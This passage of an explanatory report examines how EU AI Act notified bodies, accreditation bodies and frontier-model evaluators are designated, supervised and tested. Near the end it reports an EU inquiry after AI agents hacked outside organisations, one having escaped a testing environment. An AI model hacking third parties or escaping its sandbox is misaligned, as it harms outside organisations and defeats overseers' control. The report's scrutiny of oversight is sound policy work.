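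But neither company said that a member state had designated it or notified the Commission, and Annex XIV confirms that only designated bodies may carry out assessments under the Act. The Dutch accreditations were a step towards designation. Assessors normally seek accreditation where they are established, so both companies would probably also apply for designation in the Netherlands. The Dutch law on AI authorities was still a draft in June, so in March the Netherlands had no notifying authority under the AI Act to designate them.

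The accreditations also came before any harmonised standard for the Act existed and before any provider needed a certificate, so the accreditation council must have had few, if any, real assessments to observe. This may be why BSI's accreditation is temporary, although BSI gives no reason.

Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, was much less optimistic. It said in May 2026 that designation could begin only after the EU and national governments had adopted implementing legislation, perhaps in early 2027. That date looks realistic for the Netherlands and much of the medical device industry, but an assessor in Denmark, Italy or Germany could have applied in 2026. The rules on notification already applied, and the EU's list of codes came into force in July. Denmark and Italy had authorities. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* explains that existing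 product authorities will take on the AI Act's tasks unless the government or legislature decides otherwise, and the agency already has this role for radio equipment.

There are therefore most likely no notified bodies in the middle of 2026, and probably none or very few at the end of the year. This is an inference from how far the countries and companies had got, and the Commission's list in NANDO takes precedence over it. A provider looking for an assessor should check that list, including the codes, rather than rely on a press release about accreditation.

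### Will there be enough assessors?

In October 2025, Team-NB warned the Commission that having too few organisations to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the regulation, according to Taylor (2025) in *Euro Roundup*. In May 2026 it said that the one-year postponement for regulated products did not make up for almost two years in which governments had done little to enable designation. If designation starts in early 2027, assessors will have about a year and a half to qualify and then assess every medical device that needs a certificate by August 2028. Late standards also complicate each assessment. Team-NB expects bottlenecks towards the deadline and a failed implementation for medical devices if policy does not change.

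Its members would gain from an easier designation process, so one might give the warning slightly less weight. But they have been through a similar process under the EU's medical device laws and know better than most organisations how long it takes. The legislators accepted at least part of the complaint when they postponed the rules.

The amendment helps product assessors most, by giving them more time, the single application and the interim power. It also makes a product-law authority the notifying authority for single applications by default, so a country doesn't always have to create a new one first. But the single application is available only where the product law provides for it, and the amendment does not increase the number of AI experts available for assessors to hire.

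Biometric assessors have no product law through which to make a single application, and the interim power does not extend to them. They still need a notifying authority under the AI Act itself, and they have until 2 December 2027, eight months less than assessors covered by product law. If harmonised standards are still missing then, whichever companies have been designated will have to assess every new biometric system that public authorities do not assess themselves.

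## How are notified bodies supervised, and is their performance tested?

A national authority must monitor each notified body after the member state designates it. The authority can demand the body's files, investigate it and withdraw its designation, and the European Commission can intervene if the member state does nothing. But the AI Act does not require anyone to test whether a notified body's conclusions are correct. Accreditation fills part of this gap. Accreditation bodies normally visit accredited assessors at least every two years, and accredited laboratories must compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can. This may not help much, because accreditation is optional and the duty to compare results applies only to testing, which a notified body may rarely do itself.

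### The supervisory tools in the Act

Osborne Clarke's text of the Act contains six main tools for supervising notified bodies:

| Article | What triggers it | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Standing duty | Notifying authority, or the national accreditation body if the state prefers | Monitors the notified body |
| 34 | Request from the notifying authority | Notified body | Hands over all relevant documents, including the provider's |
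| 36 | Sufficient reason to think that the body no longer qualifies or is neglecting its obligations | Notifying authority | Investigates, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation |
| 37 | Reasons to doubt the body's competence or compliance | European Commission | Investigates, asks the member state to act, and can act itself if the state does not |
| 38 | Standing duty | Commission, notifying authorities and notified bodies | Coordinate through a group of notified bodies |
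| 45 | Decisions on certificates, certain other events, or a request | Notified body | Informs the notifying authority and other notified bodies |

The Act gives few details of the monitoring. The notifying authorities of all member states must develop their procedures together, so they could agree on how often to visit an assessor and what to examine. A notified body must also update its application documents whenever a relevant change occurs. If the Danish testing company's only face recognition specialist left, the company ought to report this, but it would be the first to judge whether the change was relevant.

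The power to demand documents is probably the best tool for finding wrong decisions. It covers the provider's own documentation, so an authority's engineer could review the file on the stadium software and notice that every test image came from a well-lit gate. But Article 34 does not require the authority to review any files, and the engineer would have to be about as skilled as the original assessors.

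Under Article 45, a notified body must tell its notifying authority about every certificate it issues, refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws. It must also report any requests from market surveillance authorities for information about its assessments, since such a request may mean that a certified system has caused problems. The notifying authority could use these reports to calculate how often each notified body refuses a certificate. A notified body that had approved all 60 systems it assessed would deserve a closer look, though its clients might just have prepared well.

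Notified bodies must also tell each other about refusals and withdrawals, but they share details of the certificates they have issued only on request. If one body refuses the stadium software and a second approves it, and the provider has not improved it in between, the two have disagreed about the same system. This is close to an unplanned interlaboratory comparison, but nobody has a duty to find out which body was right.

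The coordination group could be a natural place to discuss such cases. The Commission must ensure that the group exists and operates properly, and each notifying authority must ensure that its notified bodies take part, directly or through representatives. The Commission must also provide for notifying authorities to exchange knowledge and good practice. The group could have all its members assess the same system and compare the results, but Article 38 requires only coordination and cooperation.

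If a notified body appears to be failing, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36* requires the notifying authority to investigate without delay and "with the utmost diligence". The authority must tell the body the objections and hear its reply. If the authority finds a failure, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is, and immediately inform the Commission and the other member states.

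The Commission's own power is a safeguard against a national authority that protects its local assessors. According to the European Commission's *Article 37*, the Commission investigates "where necessary" and can demand the notifying authority's information about the assessor. If it finds that the assessor does not qualify, it asks the member state to take corrective measures. Only if the state fails to do so can the Commission suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself, using a procedure that involves a committee of national representatives. (The Commission has separate rules for withdrawing tasks that it has delegated to a notified body itself.)

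Both kinds of investigation start with a suspicion, which a lenient assessor may not arouse. Providers have a reason to complain about an assessor that fails their system, but not about one that certifies it too easily, so complaints are more likely to draw attention to strict assessors than to careless ones. A supporter whom the stadium software wrongly picked out might complain to the stadium, but would probably never learn who had certified the software.

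### What happens to existing certificates

An assessor that loses its designation may have issued dozens of certificates, some of them sound. Article 36 is meant to remove the unsound ones without forcing every provider off the market. Suppose Denmark withdraws the Danish company's designation on 1 March 2029, after the company has certified the stadium software for a provider in Belgium.

The Danish authority has to assess how the withdrawal affects the certificates. It must make the assessor suspend or withdraw any "unduly issued" certificates within a reasonable period set by the authority. Article 36 does not define "unduly issued" or require anyone to retest the systems. If the authority looked only for missing paperwork, the stadium certificate would probably remain in force, because the file contains a properly signed report with a low error rate.

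A certificate that survives this review remains valid for nine months, on two conditions. The Belgian authority must confirm that the software poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body must confirm in writing that it takes immediate responsibility for the software. The timetable would then be:

- By 11 March 2029, the Danish assessor must tell the provider that it has lost its designation.
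- By about 1 June 2029, the Danish authority must report its findings on the certificates to the Commission and the other member states.
- On 1 December 2029, the nine months end.
- By 1 March 2030, the new notified body must complete its own assessment.

The certificate would therefore expire three months before the new assessor's deadline. The Belgian authority can extend it by three months at a time, up to "12 months in total". The wording seems closer to limiting the extensions alone, which would let the certificate last until 1 December 2030. If the limit instead covers the whole period since the withdrawal, the certificate must end on 1 March 2030, which fits the new assessor's deadline better.

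Suspensions and restrictions are easier on providers. Certificates stay valid if the notifying authority confirms within one month that they pose no risk and sets out a timeline for fixing the notified body's problems. They also stay valid if the authority confirms that the body will not issue, amend or reissue relevant certificates during the suspension, and states whether the body can still look after the existing ones. If it can't, the provider has three months to confirm in writing that another notified body has temporarily taken over.

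A notified body may also close voluntarily, but must give a year's notice if the closure is planned. Its certificates can remain valid for nine months afterwards if another body takes responsibility and completes a full assessment within that time.

These rules depend on a replacement being available. If only two notified bodies in Europe held the codes for face recognition and one lost its designation, the other might not have enough staff to take on its clients, whose certificates would then lapse. An authority aware of this would have a reason to suspend the designation instead of withdrawing it, or to do nothing. A shortage of assessors therefore weakens supervision as well as delaying providers.

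### What the Act leaves out

Articles 28 to 39 set no interval between reviews of a notified body. An assessor without accreditation has to supply the documents needed for "regular monitoring", and its authority has to show the Commission that arrangements for this exist. A yearly visit would count as regular, but so might a questionnaire every four years. (EU medical device law, by contrast, requires a yearly review.)

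These articles also do not require anyone to watch a notified body carry out an assessment, or to test it with a system that has a known fault. An authority could meet every clear requirement in the text by checking only whether the Danish company still had enough staff, insurance and independence.

The Act doesn't forbid such tests, and the notifying authorities could write them into the monitoring procedures they develop together. Notified bodies might resist, because Article 34 obliges them to hand over documents but no article expressly obliges them to admit observers or sit a test. An authority could reply that it cannot verify an assessor's competence in any other way, which seems reasonable, but a written duty would be safer.

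The supervision rules don't clearly cover two other kinds of assessor. When police or immigration authorities are going to use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, and Articles 28 to 39 contain no procedure for checking its assessments. Article 39 also allows assessors from countries that have an agreement with the EU to do the work of notified bodies. These assessors must meet the same requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance, but the article doesn't specify who monitors them.

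Under Article 32, if an assessor meets harmonised standards for assessors, authorities must presume that it meets the Article 31 requirements that those standards cover. The standards used in accreditation could therefore make checks stricter by supplying tests that the Act lacks.

### Surveillance by accreditation bodies

Accreditation bodies work under ISO/IEC 17011, which is more specific than the Act about timing. ISO (2017) limits an accreditation cycle to five years. At least every two years, the accreditation body must assess a sample of the assessor's accredited activities and make an on-site visit. If a visit makes no sense, for instance because the assessor works entirely online, the accreditation body can use another technique but must justify it. Before the cycle ends, the accreditation body reassesses the assessor against all the requirements. It can also carry out an extra assessment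 after a complaint or an important change. ISO reviewed the standard in 2023 and left it unchanged.

The standard gives ten examples of assessment techniques, including visits, unannounced visits, interviews, file review, witnessing and a review of the assessor's results in proficiency tests. An accreditation body doesn't have to use them all, but its team must assess how the assessor performs a representative sample of its work. The accreditation body must consider the risk attached to each activity when choosing the sample.

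The accreditation body has less freedom to skip witnessing than most of the other techniques. It must plan witnessing "where appropriate or applicable" and give reasons if it leaves it out. The assessor must arrange for observers on request, and where applicable its contracts must oblige its clients to let them in. If the Danish company were accredited, the stadium software's provider could not keep the observers out of its offices. If the observers found a fault, they would record it, and the assessor would have to analyse the cause and correct the fault by a deadline. The observers may not recommend a specific solution. The accreditation body must also observe its own assessors at work, normally at least every three years.

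An accreditation body will probably watch an accredited notified body at work at least occasionally, but perhaps very rarely. The International Accreditation Forum's 2019 rules on how much to witness apply to certifiers of management systems, and even for them the minimum can be low. *Question 45.8 ISO/IEC 17021-1* (2023), from European Accreditation, the European association of accreditation bodies, covers certifiers that issue fewer than 50 certificates a year. It says that the rules set no written minimum for very small certifiers over a five-year period, but imply at least one witnessed audit for the selected industry codes. National accreditation bodies can ask for more. The association classes assessors under Annex VII as product certifiers, so those rules don't apply to them. The number of assessments witnessed instead depends on the accreditation body's own programme and any rules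 for the sector.

The accreditation body must publish suspensions and withdrawals of accreditation, with their dates and scope, but it treats most other information from the process as confidential. A provider or a stadium operator could therefore learn that an assessor had lost its accreditation, but would not ordinarily learn that observers had found serious mistakes which the assessor later corrected.

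### The duty to compare results

Laboratory accreditation requires more than observation. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires them to monitor their performance by comparing their results with those of other laboratories, where such comparisons are "available and appropriate". This is the closest the accreditation system comes to testing whether an assessor gets the right answer.

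ILAC, whose role Global ACI has now taken over, turned this clause into a policy for accreditation bodies. Every laboratory must have a plan for taking part in comparisons, and before granting accreditation, the accreditation body must judge whether the plan adequately covers the laboratory's work. It must also decide in advance how it will treat persistent poor performance and how comparison results will affect its future assessments of the laboratory. The policy gives preference to proficiency tests over comparisons that serve other purposes.

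ILAC doesn't prescribe how often a laboratory should take part. It refers to guidance from European co-operation for Accreditation, known as EA-4/18, which bases the frequency on risk and on the laboratory's other quality checks. Under ILAC's summary of this guidance, a laboratory should consider more frequent tests if:

- its technical staff change often or lack experience
- its methods are complex or unstable
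- it has few reference materials against which to check its results
- people will use its results for important decisions, as in forensic science or medicine.

An AI testing laboratory would seem to need frequent comparisons on almost all of these grounds. Its methods may change with each generation of models, and few AI systems have had their faults independently measured.

The word "available" weakens this duty considerably. ILAC suggests that a proficiency test counts as available only if a competent organiser offers it in a language the laboratory understands, can provide results soon enough, and would not first have to develop the test. In a new field, laboratories don't have to take part until somebody offers a test, but organisers have little reason to develop one until enough laboratories want to take part.

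A regulator could create demand for a proficiency test by making it compulsory. ILAC and UKAS both recognise that regulators may do this, and UKAS's draft policy also lets UKAS itself require a particular test where it considers this necessary to demonstrate competence. UKAS does not accredit notified bodies for the EU, but the same approach would work there. If the Commission or the notifying authorities required every laboratory that tests face recognition to take a yearly proficiency test, an organiser would know that it had customers.

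### Does the duty reach notified bodies?

Most notified bodies under the AI Act will probably be certifiers, whether or not they are also laboratories. ISO/IEC 17065, the preferred accreditation standard for Annex VII, doesn't itself contain a comparison duty. But as European Accreditation's *EA Accreditation for Notification (AfN) Project* (2026) points out, it applies ISO/IEC 17025 to any testing a certifier does, so the comparison duty in ISO/IEC 17025 covers that testing too. ILAC's 2024 policy supports this reading, because it extended the comparison rules from laboratories to every accredited body that carries out tests.

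The duty therefore applies only to testing. If the Danish company measures the stadium software's error rate itself, it should compare its results with other laboratories' where it can. If it hires a laboratory to measure it, the laboratory's testing must meet the same requirements. If the company only reads the provider's test reports and accepts them, the duty does not apply, because the company has done no testing.

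Under Annex VII, an assessor that always overlooked providers' bad tests would seldom have to do its own testing. The comparison duty would therefore affect it less than it would affect an assessor that was good at spotting bad tests.

It is technically feasible to compare how well assessors spot bad tests. An organiser could give several notified bodies copies of the same technical file and see which of them noticed that the test images all came from well-lit gates. UKAS notes that ISO/IEC revised its standard for proficiency test organisers in 2023 so that its terms cover all types of assessor and their activities. A comparison of certifiers' judgements would fit that standard, but neither the AI Act nor ISO/IEC 17065, as the association describes it, requires one.

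### Are there any proficiency schemes for AI testing?

There appears to be no established proficiency scheme for laboratories that test AI, though a small or new one could easily escape notice. Biometric laboratories are the most likely exception, since companies were testing fingerprint and face recognition products long before the AI Act, but it is unclear whether these laboratories have a scheme. A laboratory can look for schemes in EPTIS, an international database that both ILAC and UKAS refer to. Public rankings of face recognition algorithms would not be a substitute, because they measure the algorithms rather than a laboratory's ability to test them correctly.

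If a laboratory finds no suitable scheme and checks its results another way, ILAC requires the accreditation body to verify that the alternative ensures valid results. This condition could be demanding, but a laboratory that checks its results by repeating the test will mainly find random errors. If the pathogen laboratory asked each of its 400 questions once more, it would probably again get useful answers to about two of them and conclude that its method was reliable.

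A small comparison between laboratories would be more informative, and ILAC accepts these where no proficiency test is available. European co-operation for Accreditation has published guidelines, EA-4/21, for judging whether a small comparison is adequate. DEKRA and BSI, which both announced Dutch accreditations for biometric systems in March 2026, could each test the same face recognition software and compare error rates. If one laboratory reported 1 false match per 10,000 faces and the other reported 40, at least one of them would need to explain its result. They are competitors and might not want to share their methods, so an accreditation body or the coordination group might have to arrange the comparison.

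A laboratory could also join a scheme that covers only an important part of its work, which ILAC considers acceptable if nothing closer exists. For instance, an organiser might offer a test on measuring false matches long before anyone could offer one on assessing a whole biometric system. Starting this way seems more realistic than waiting for a complete scheme.

### Assessors without accreditation

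The AI Act does not require assessors to be accredited. An assessor that applies without an accreditation certificate has no accreditation cycle, and no accreditation body witnesses its work. It also has no duty to compare its test results unless its national authority imposes one. The authority has to design the monitoring itself, and it may have only one or two people who understand AI.

The Act partly compensates for this. During the longer objection period for unaccredited assessors, the other member states and the Commission receive evidence of how the authority will monitor the applicant. They could object to a plan that included no visits or witnessed assessments. Where a member state leaves the monitoring to its national accreditation body, that body would probably use methods similar to those it uses for accreditation.

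Medical devices are the most important case, because many future AI products will be medical devices. European Accreditation's report notes that the EU's medical device laws do not use accreditation to show that notified bodies are competent. An assessor that enters the AI Act through those laws may therefore never deal with an accreditation body, and accreditation would not bind it to the comparison rules in ISO/IEC 17025. Medical device law still subjects it to separate supervision.

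Even accredited assessors may be checked differently in different countries. European Accreditation cites a 2014 evaluation by Commission staff, in which industry and national authorities worried that the consistency of accreditation varied greatly across the EU. The association responded with its list of preferred standards. The list has no legal force, as Jacobs and colleagues say, but since April 2023 the association has required its members to follow it unless a notifying authority has published a different choice. This should make accreditations easier to compare, but it does not determine how many assessments each accreditation body observes or how well its staff understand them.

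EU legislators may soon have a chance to change these rules, because the Commission's 2026 work programme includes an update of the general framework for EU product law. According to Jacobs and colleagues, changes to the EU's accreditation regulation would take effect directly, whereas changes to the assessment procedures would first have to be written into each product law. No specific proposal had appeared when they wrote. The reform could require notified bodies to take part in comparisons of their judgements, but this requirement would not cover unaccredited assessors unless legislators also made accreditation compulsory.

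### Assessors that use AI in their own work

A technical file for a high-risk system can be very long, and an assessor with few specialists may be tempted to let a language model read it. Notified bodies have begun to use AI. *AI for conformity assessments*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports on a conference panel in Barcelona about how notified bodies and healthcare manufacturers use it. In March 2026 the British and German accreditation bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, published a joint bulletin, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*.

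The bulletin explains how existing requirements apply, starting with the duty to report significant changes, and creates no new ones. An accredited assessor that introduces AI into its assessments must inform its accreditation body at the earliest opportunity. It must describe the system and its training data, where in the process it uses the system, and how far it relies on the results. The accreditation body can then decide whether to carry out an additional assessment.

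The safeguards an assessor needs when it uses AI depend on the task. If the AI translates internal emails, the assessor mainly has to protect confidential information. Translating a provider's technical documentation requires stricter safeguards, because a mistranslated sentence could affect the decision. If the AI gives advice on an assessment, the assessor must validate the system, train its staff to notice errors, and guard against *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An AI system that keeps learning may need continuous validation.

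UKAS and DAkkS require a person to make the final decision on conformity, however good the AI is. This keeps someone responsible for the certificate, but it cannot ensure that this person has seen the problem. If an AI tool summarises the file on the stadium software and omits that nobody tested it in poor light, a reviewer who reads only the summary will make a bad decision because they don't know about the missing test.

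Validation should help here if assessors take it seriously. The obvious way to validate a tool that reads technical files is to give it files with known faults and count how many it finds. The bulletin does not prescribe this method. An assessor that used it would be testing its software in a way that neither the AI Act nor the accreditation standards require for the human experts who read the same files.

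## Who evaluates general-purpose and frontier models under EU law?

Notified bodies assess high-risk AI systems, but not the general-purpose models on which companies build many systems. The developer of a general-purpose model evaluates it. If the model is among the most capable and its developer has signed the EU's code of practice, the developer must normally also bring in outside evaluators, but it chooses them and decides whether they are qualified. The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so. The rules for all these evaluators cover expertise, independence and security, but they do not require anyone to test whether an evaluator's findings are correct.

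### The developer's duty

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which is the risk of large-scale harm across the EU that is specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model cause harm). The article doesn't require an outside evaluator. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

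That requirement comes from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice published in 2025. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The European Parliament and Council say such codes have limited legal effect because following one does not create a presumption of conformity. But providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a company that does not sign must comply in some other way. It could argue that tests by its own staff satisfy Article 55.

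### When a signatory needs an outside evaluator

The chapter lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must run its own evaluations and, with two exceptions, also have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk.

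The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing model, the safe reference model. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The signatory must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of a model already on sale might qualify.

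The second exception applies if the signatory searches early and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The chapter's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory can then go ahead without an external evaluation, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer could use the exceptions one after the other to bring two models in a row to market without an outside evaluation. If it found no evaluator for the first model, completed the rest of the assessment and reported to the AI Office, that model could become the safe reference for the second. A model sold before the Commission published the chapter can also serve as a reference, even if nobody outside the company tested it.

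The first draft made a broader call for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office and third parties, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. A comment on a draft, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025* in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed that external assessment only be encouraged, and only if the model posed additional risks, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. The final chapter has exceptions that resemble the first and third conditions but not the second, so having excellent in-house experts does not exempt a developer from using outside ones.

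### What makes an evaluator qualified

Under the chapter, an adequately qualified external evaluator must:

- have significant expertise in the particular risk, and be technically skilled and experienced in evaluating models
- have appropriate information security protocols, both internal and external
- have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

The evaluator must also have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory and must reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control. The chapter does not specify what share of an evaluator's income can come from one developer before the evaluator becomes financially dependent.

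The chapter also lists indicative qualifications for evaluation teams in general, such as a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a recognised evaluation method, or three years of work in a relevant field. These presumably apply to external teams too, since the same appendix covers those teams. The signatory must give evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

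The pathogen laboratory could satisfy all of these criteria. But it asks each question only once, which would probably break a different rule that an evaluation must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. If a determined user would rephrase the questions and keep trying, the laboratory must do the same. The rule addresses the right problem, but the signatory is responsible for making sure that its own evaluations follow the rule, and the signatory would benefit from a low score.

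### What the AI Office sees

The AI Office does not approve the evaluator in advance. It learns about the choice from the Model Report, which the signatory must normally submit by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the signatory must explain why it chose the evaluator, or why an exception applied, and include any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

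For each relevant evaluation, the report must describe the method and contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more. Suppose two of the laboratory's 400 questions had produced dangerous answers. Five random samples would have only about a 2.5 per cent chance of including either of them. But the samples would show single questions without any follow-up, and a skilled official might realise that the laboratory had given up too easily.

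The AI Office may find it harder to get samples from an external evaluation, because the signatory is not allowed to store or analyse an outside evaluator's inputs and outputs without express permission. This keeps secret test questions from the developer, but the AI Office may then need the evaluator's cooperation.

The chapter's rules on safety margins come closest to covering an evaluator's performance. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a margin for the limitations of its assessments, and one example given is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". That accuracy is worth considering, but someone would first have to measure it.

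After release, the signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as similarly safe are exempt. The signatory selects these evaluators using criteria it publishes. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

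With this access, a second laboratory could contradict the first. If the second laboratory kept rephrasing the questions and got useful help on 60 of the 400, the signatory would have to update its Model Report, because its risk assessment would look materially inaccurate. The chapter does not require anyone to find out why the first laboratory missed the problem.

### Evaluations by the Commission

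Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do so to investigate systemic risks, or to assess whether the provider complies with the Act when the provider's information is not enough to judge. Article 92 also requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission did so in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

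The Commission can demand the source code, the model's parameters and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal how the Commission is testing the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, gives the maximum fine under the new enforcement powers as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

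The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. They must meet the criteria for the scientific panel, a group of experts who support enforcement and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. Article 68 requires panel members to be able to demonstrate expertise in AI, independence from any AI provider, and an ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Finding known faults in a test model would be the most direct way to demonstrate accuracy, but the Commission could also accept a good list of publications. The panel's implementing regulation, on EUR-Lex, covers members' independence, impartiality and pay.

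When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This is stricter than the code, which sets no such period. But laboratories gain experience of frontier models mainly by working with the companies that develop them. A laboratory that evaluates models for signatories may therefore look less suitable to the Commission, and there are few to choose from.

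The Commission can find experts in three ways:

- It can publish an open call with selection criteria, and may use the call to create a standing list from which it appoints experts later.
- It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
- It can use the EU's public procurement procedures.

In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for technical assistance contracts worth about €9 million in total, divided mostly by type of risk. Contracts like these could easily include a performance test, with renewal depending on whether the contractor finds faults that the AI Office has planted in a model. It is unclear whether any of the Office's contracts include such a condition.

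After appointment, an expert has to remain independent and keep information secure. The implementing regulation lets the Commission end the appointment if the expert does not do both, or if the provider under evaluation proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. The provider could in principle use this last ground against an inaccurate expert, but it would have little reason to complain about a lenient one, as is also true of a notified body's client.

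The procedure for fines is also better at catching false alarms than at finding missed dangers. Before the Commission fines a provider, it must give the provider at least 21 days to comment on the preliminary findings, and the provider's outside technical experts can examine the evidence. This is fair to the provider and should expose many false alarms. But if the evaluator missed a danger, there would usually be no proceedings.

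### Use of these powers since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

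Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said the AI Office's requests for information to the companies covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

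If the answers are also insufficient, the AI Office would have grounds to evaluate the models under Article 92. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that at least one of the agents had escaped from a testing environment. No Article 92 evaluation appears to have become public by early December 2026, although the Commission might not announce one.

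The AI Office may also be short of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit. A small unit will probably need outside experts more often and will have less time to check their work.

### Notified bodies that work for the Commission

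In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office responsibility for some assessments of high-risk systems. Under Article 75, it supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it, but the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body.

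In practice, the rule for systems built on a provider's own model will mainly affect biometric systems, because it excludes AI in regulated products and most other high-risk uses need no outside assessment. For example, a frontier developer might use its own model to build a tool that recognises customers' emotions during video calls. If no harmonised standards exist for the tool, the developer applies to the Commission, which entrusts the assessment to a notified body with the codes for emotion recognition and generative AI. An unrelated company that bought the model and built the same tool could choose its own notified body.

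Taking this choice away from the provider removes much of the notified body's incentive to be lenient. The provider still pays it directly, but a notified body that wants more of this work has to satisfy the Commission.

The Commission may also withdraw the task "with immediate effect" if the notified body does not perform it adequately. Article 75(1e) does not define "adequately" or require the Commission to check the body's performance. The AI Office could check by testing some of the approved systems itself, since it can order providers to give it access. A notified body that loses the task keeps its designation unless its notifying authority or the Commission takes separate action. Article 75(1e) also does not specify what happens to certificates the body has already issued on the Commission's behalf.

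Article 75a(7) lets the AI Office appoint independent external experts and auditors to help it supervise these systems. The Office can also borrow experts and auditors from national authorities with their agreement. The only criterion the paragraph sets for external appointees is independence. The implementing regulation's detailed rules on experts don't cover these appointments because they apply only to evaluations of models under Article 92.

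### Which checks apply afterwards?

| Evaluator | Who approves it | Checks after approval |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluator under the code, before release | The developer | The AI Office can review the developer's report and ask for more samples |
| External evaluator under the code, after release | The developer, using criteria it publishes | None specified |
| Independent expert under Article 92 | The Commission | Must remain independent and secure |
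| Member of the scientific panel | The Commission | Must remain independent |
| Notified body working for the Commission | A member state designates it and the Commission entrusts it with the task | Monitoring by its notifying authority; the Commission can withdraw the task |
| External auditor under Article 75a(7) | The AI Office | None specified |

Every evaluator in the table goes through some kind of entry check, although the developer carries it out for the code's evaluators. File review is possible for several of them, but the AI Office has no duty to do it in depth. The continuing independence duties resemble a periodic review without a fixed interval. Only accredited notified bodies might have to take proficiency tests or let observers watch them work. None of these rules provides for blind tests.

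### Are flexible criteria a good idea?

The main argument for flexible criteria is that frontier evaluation is a young field. It has no standard training, and a good evaluator of cyberattacks may have learned the job outside a university. The comment in the German lobby register called for the drafters to adjust their framing of evaluators' qualifications because of the state of standards, and to accept other outside help, such as rewards for people who report flaws. The final chapter describes finding the best methods as "an evolving challenge", and a fixed list of approved methods could soon be out of date. Strict formal requirements might also favour large certification companies over small laboratories that know more about dangerous capabilities.

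However, the developer interprets the criteria. "Significant domain expertise" could mean a team that has studied pathogens for a decade, or one biologist and two programmers. A developer under pressure to release a model has a reason to accept the weaker team, and the AI Office may not learn of this until the model is on sale. Developers may also apply different standards, which makes their evaluations hard to compare. But if the criteria were stricter, fewer evaluators would qualify, and a developer could more easily claim that it couldn't find one.

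Flexibility about credentials seems right, since a PhD is weak evidence that someone will find a hidden danger in a model. Letting the developer decide who is good enough is harder to defend. The Commission can already create a standing list of experts for its own evaluations, and a similar list for signatories would take that decision away from developers without prescribing a single route into the profession. The lead drafters recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. A review could add such a list and, once suitable tests exist, require evaluators to pass one before joining.

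## What do proposals for licensed frontier auditors say about testing the auditors?

None of the main proposals for auditing frontier developers would test auditors by giving them a model with known faults and counting how many they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It suggests that a second auditor could repeat an audit and that someone should measure how often auditors agree. In the other licensing designs, a public authority examines auditors before admitting them and can remove them later, but it does not have to test whether they find the faults in a model. California enacted a voluntary scheme of this kind in September 2026 and has until 2028 to write the criteria for auditors, so it could still add a test.

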